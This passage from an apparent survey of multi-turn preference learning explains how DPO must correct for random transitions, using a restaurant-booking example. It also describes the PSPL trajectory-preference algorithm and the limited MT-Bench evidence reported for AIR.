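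Each turn now has its own unknown constant. These constants can do more harm than those for the opening prompts, because a policy doesn't choose its first prompt but its first answer affects the text from which the second turn starts. Suppose an assistant can either ask a clarifying question or guess what the user wants. The best conversation that follows the question has a utility of 5, and the best that follows the guess has a utility of 3. Comparing second answers that follow the same first answer cannot reveal this gap of 2. A person who compares only the two first answers may well prefer the guess, since it looks more helpful at the time.

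Comparing entire conversations supplies the missing information. *InterMT* (2025) describes both approaches for conversations with text and images. One reward model learns from answers that share the same earlier turns, and another learns from preferences over the whole conversation. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several methods for training policies on complete conversations by extending DPO and similar techniques.

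Extending DPO requires care, because users and tools make the transitions random. The sum of rewards then contains a term that the single-answer formula does not have:

$$\sum_t r_t=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The last sum measures luck, and it is zero when the next state is certain. Suppose an assistant tries to book a restaurant, and the conversation is worth 2 if a table is free and 0 if the restaurant is full. The assistant gives the best possible reply in both cases, and the reference model would have written the same. All the log ratios are then zero, so DPO predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either conversation. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, however, prefers the lucky one 88% of the time. Fitting DPO to such choices would make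 the assistant's reply to a free table more likely and its reply to a full restaurant less likely, although neither needed to change. Correcting for luck requires an estimate of $V^*$, the kind of estimate a critic provides.

Another option is to model the randomness and plan with it. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives multi-turn conversations as a motivation for its algorithm, PSPL, which starts from a fixed set of comparisons by a possibly unreliable rater. In each round, PSPL draws two plausible pairs of reward function and transition probabilities, computes the best policy for each pair, runs both policies and collects a preference between the resulting trajectories. The planning step can use ordinary value iteration because the utility is additive and the states are finite. Agnihotri and colleagues report better results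 than earlier methods on simulated control and image generation, but these tasks do not test whether the approach works for conversations.

Evidence that multi-turn preference data improves language models is also limited. *AIR* (2025) built preference pairs in the same way from single-turn and multi-turn contexts. The multi-turn pairs raised the second-turn score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, by 0.7 but did not improve scores on single-turn tests. MT-Bench has only two turns, which gives a model little chance to benefit from asking a good question early, so it may miss much of what whole-conversation preferences could teach.
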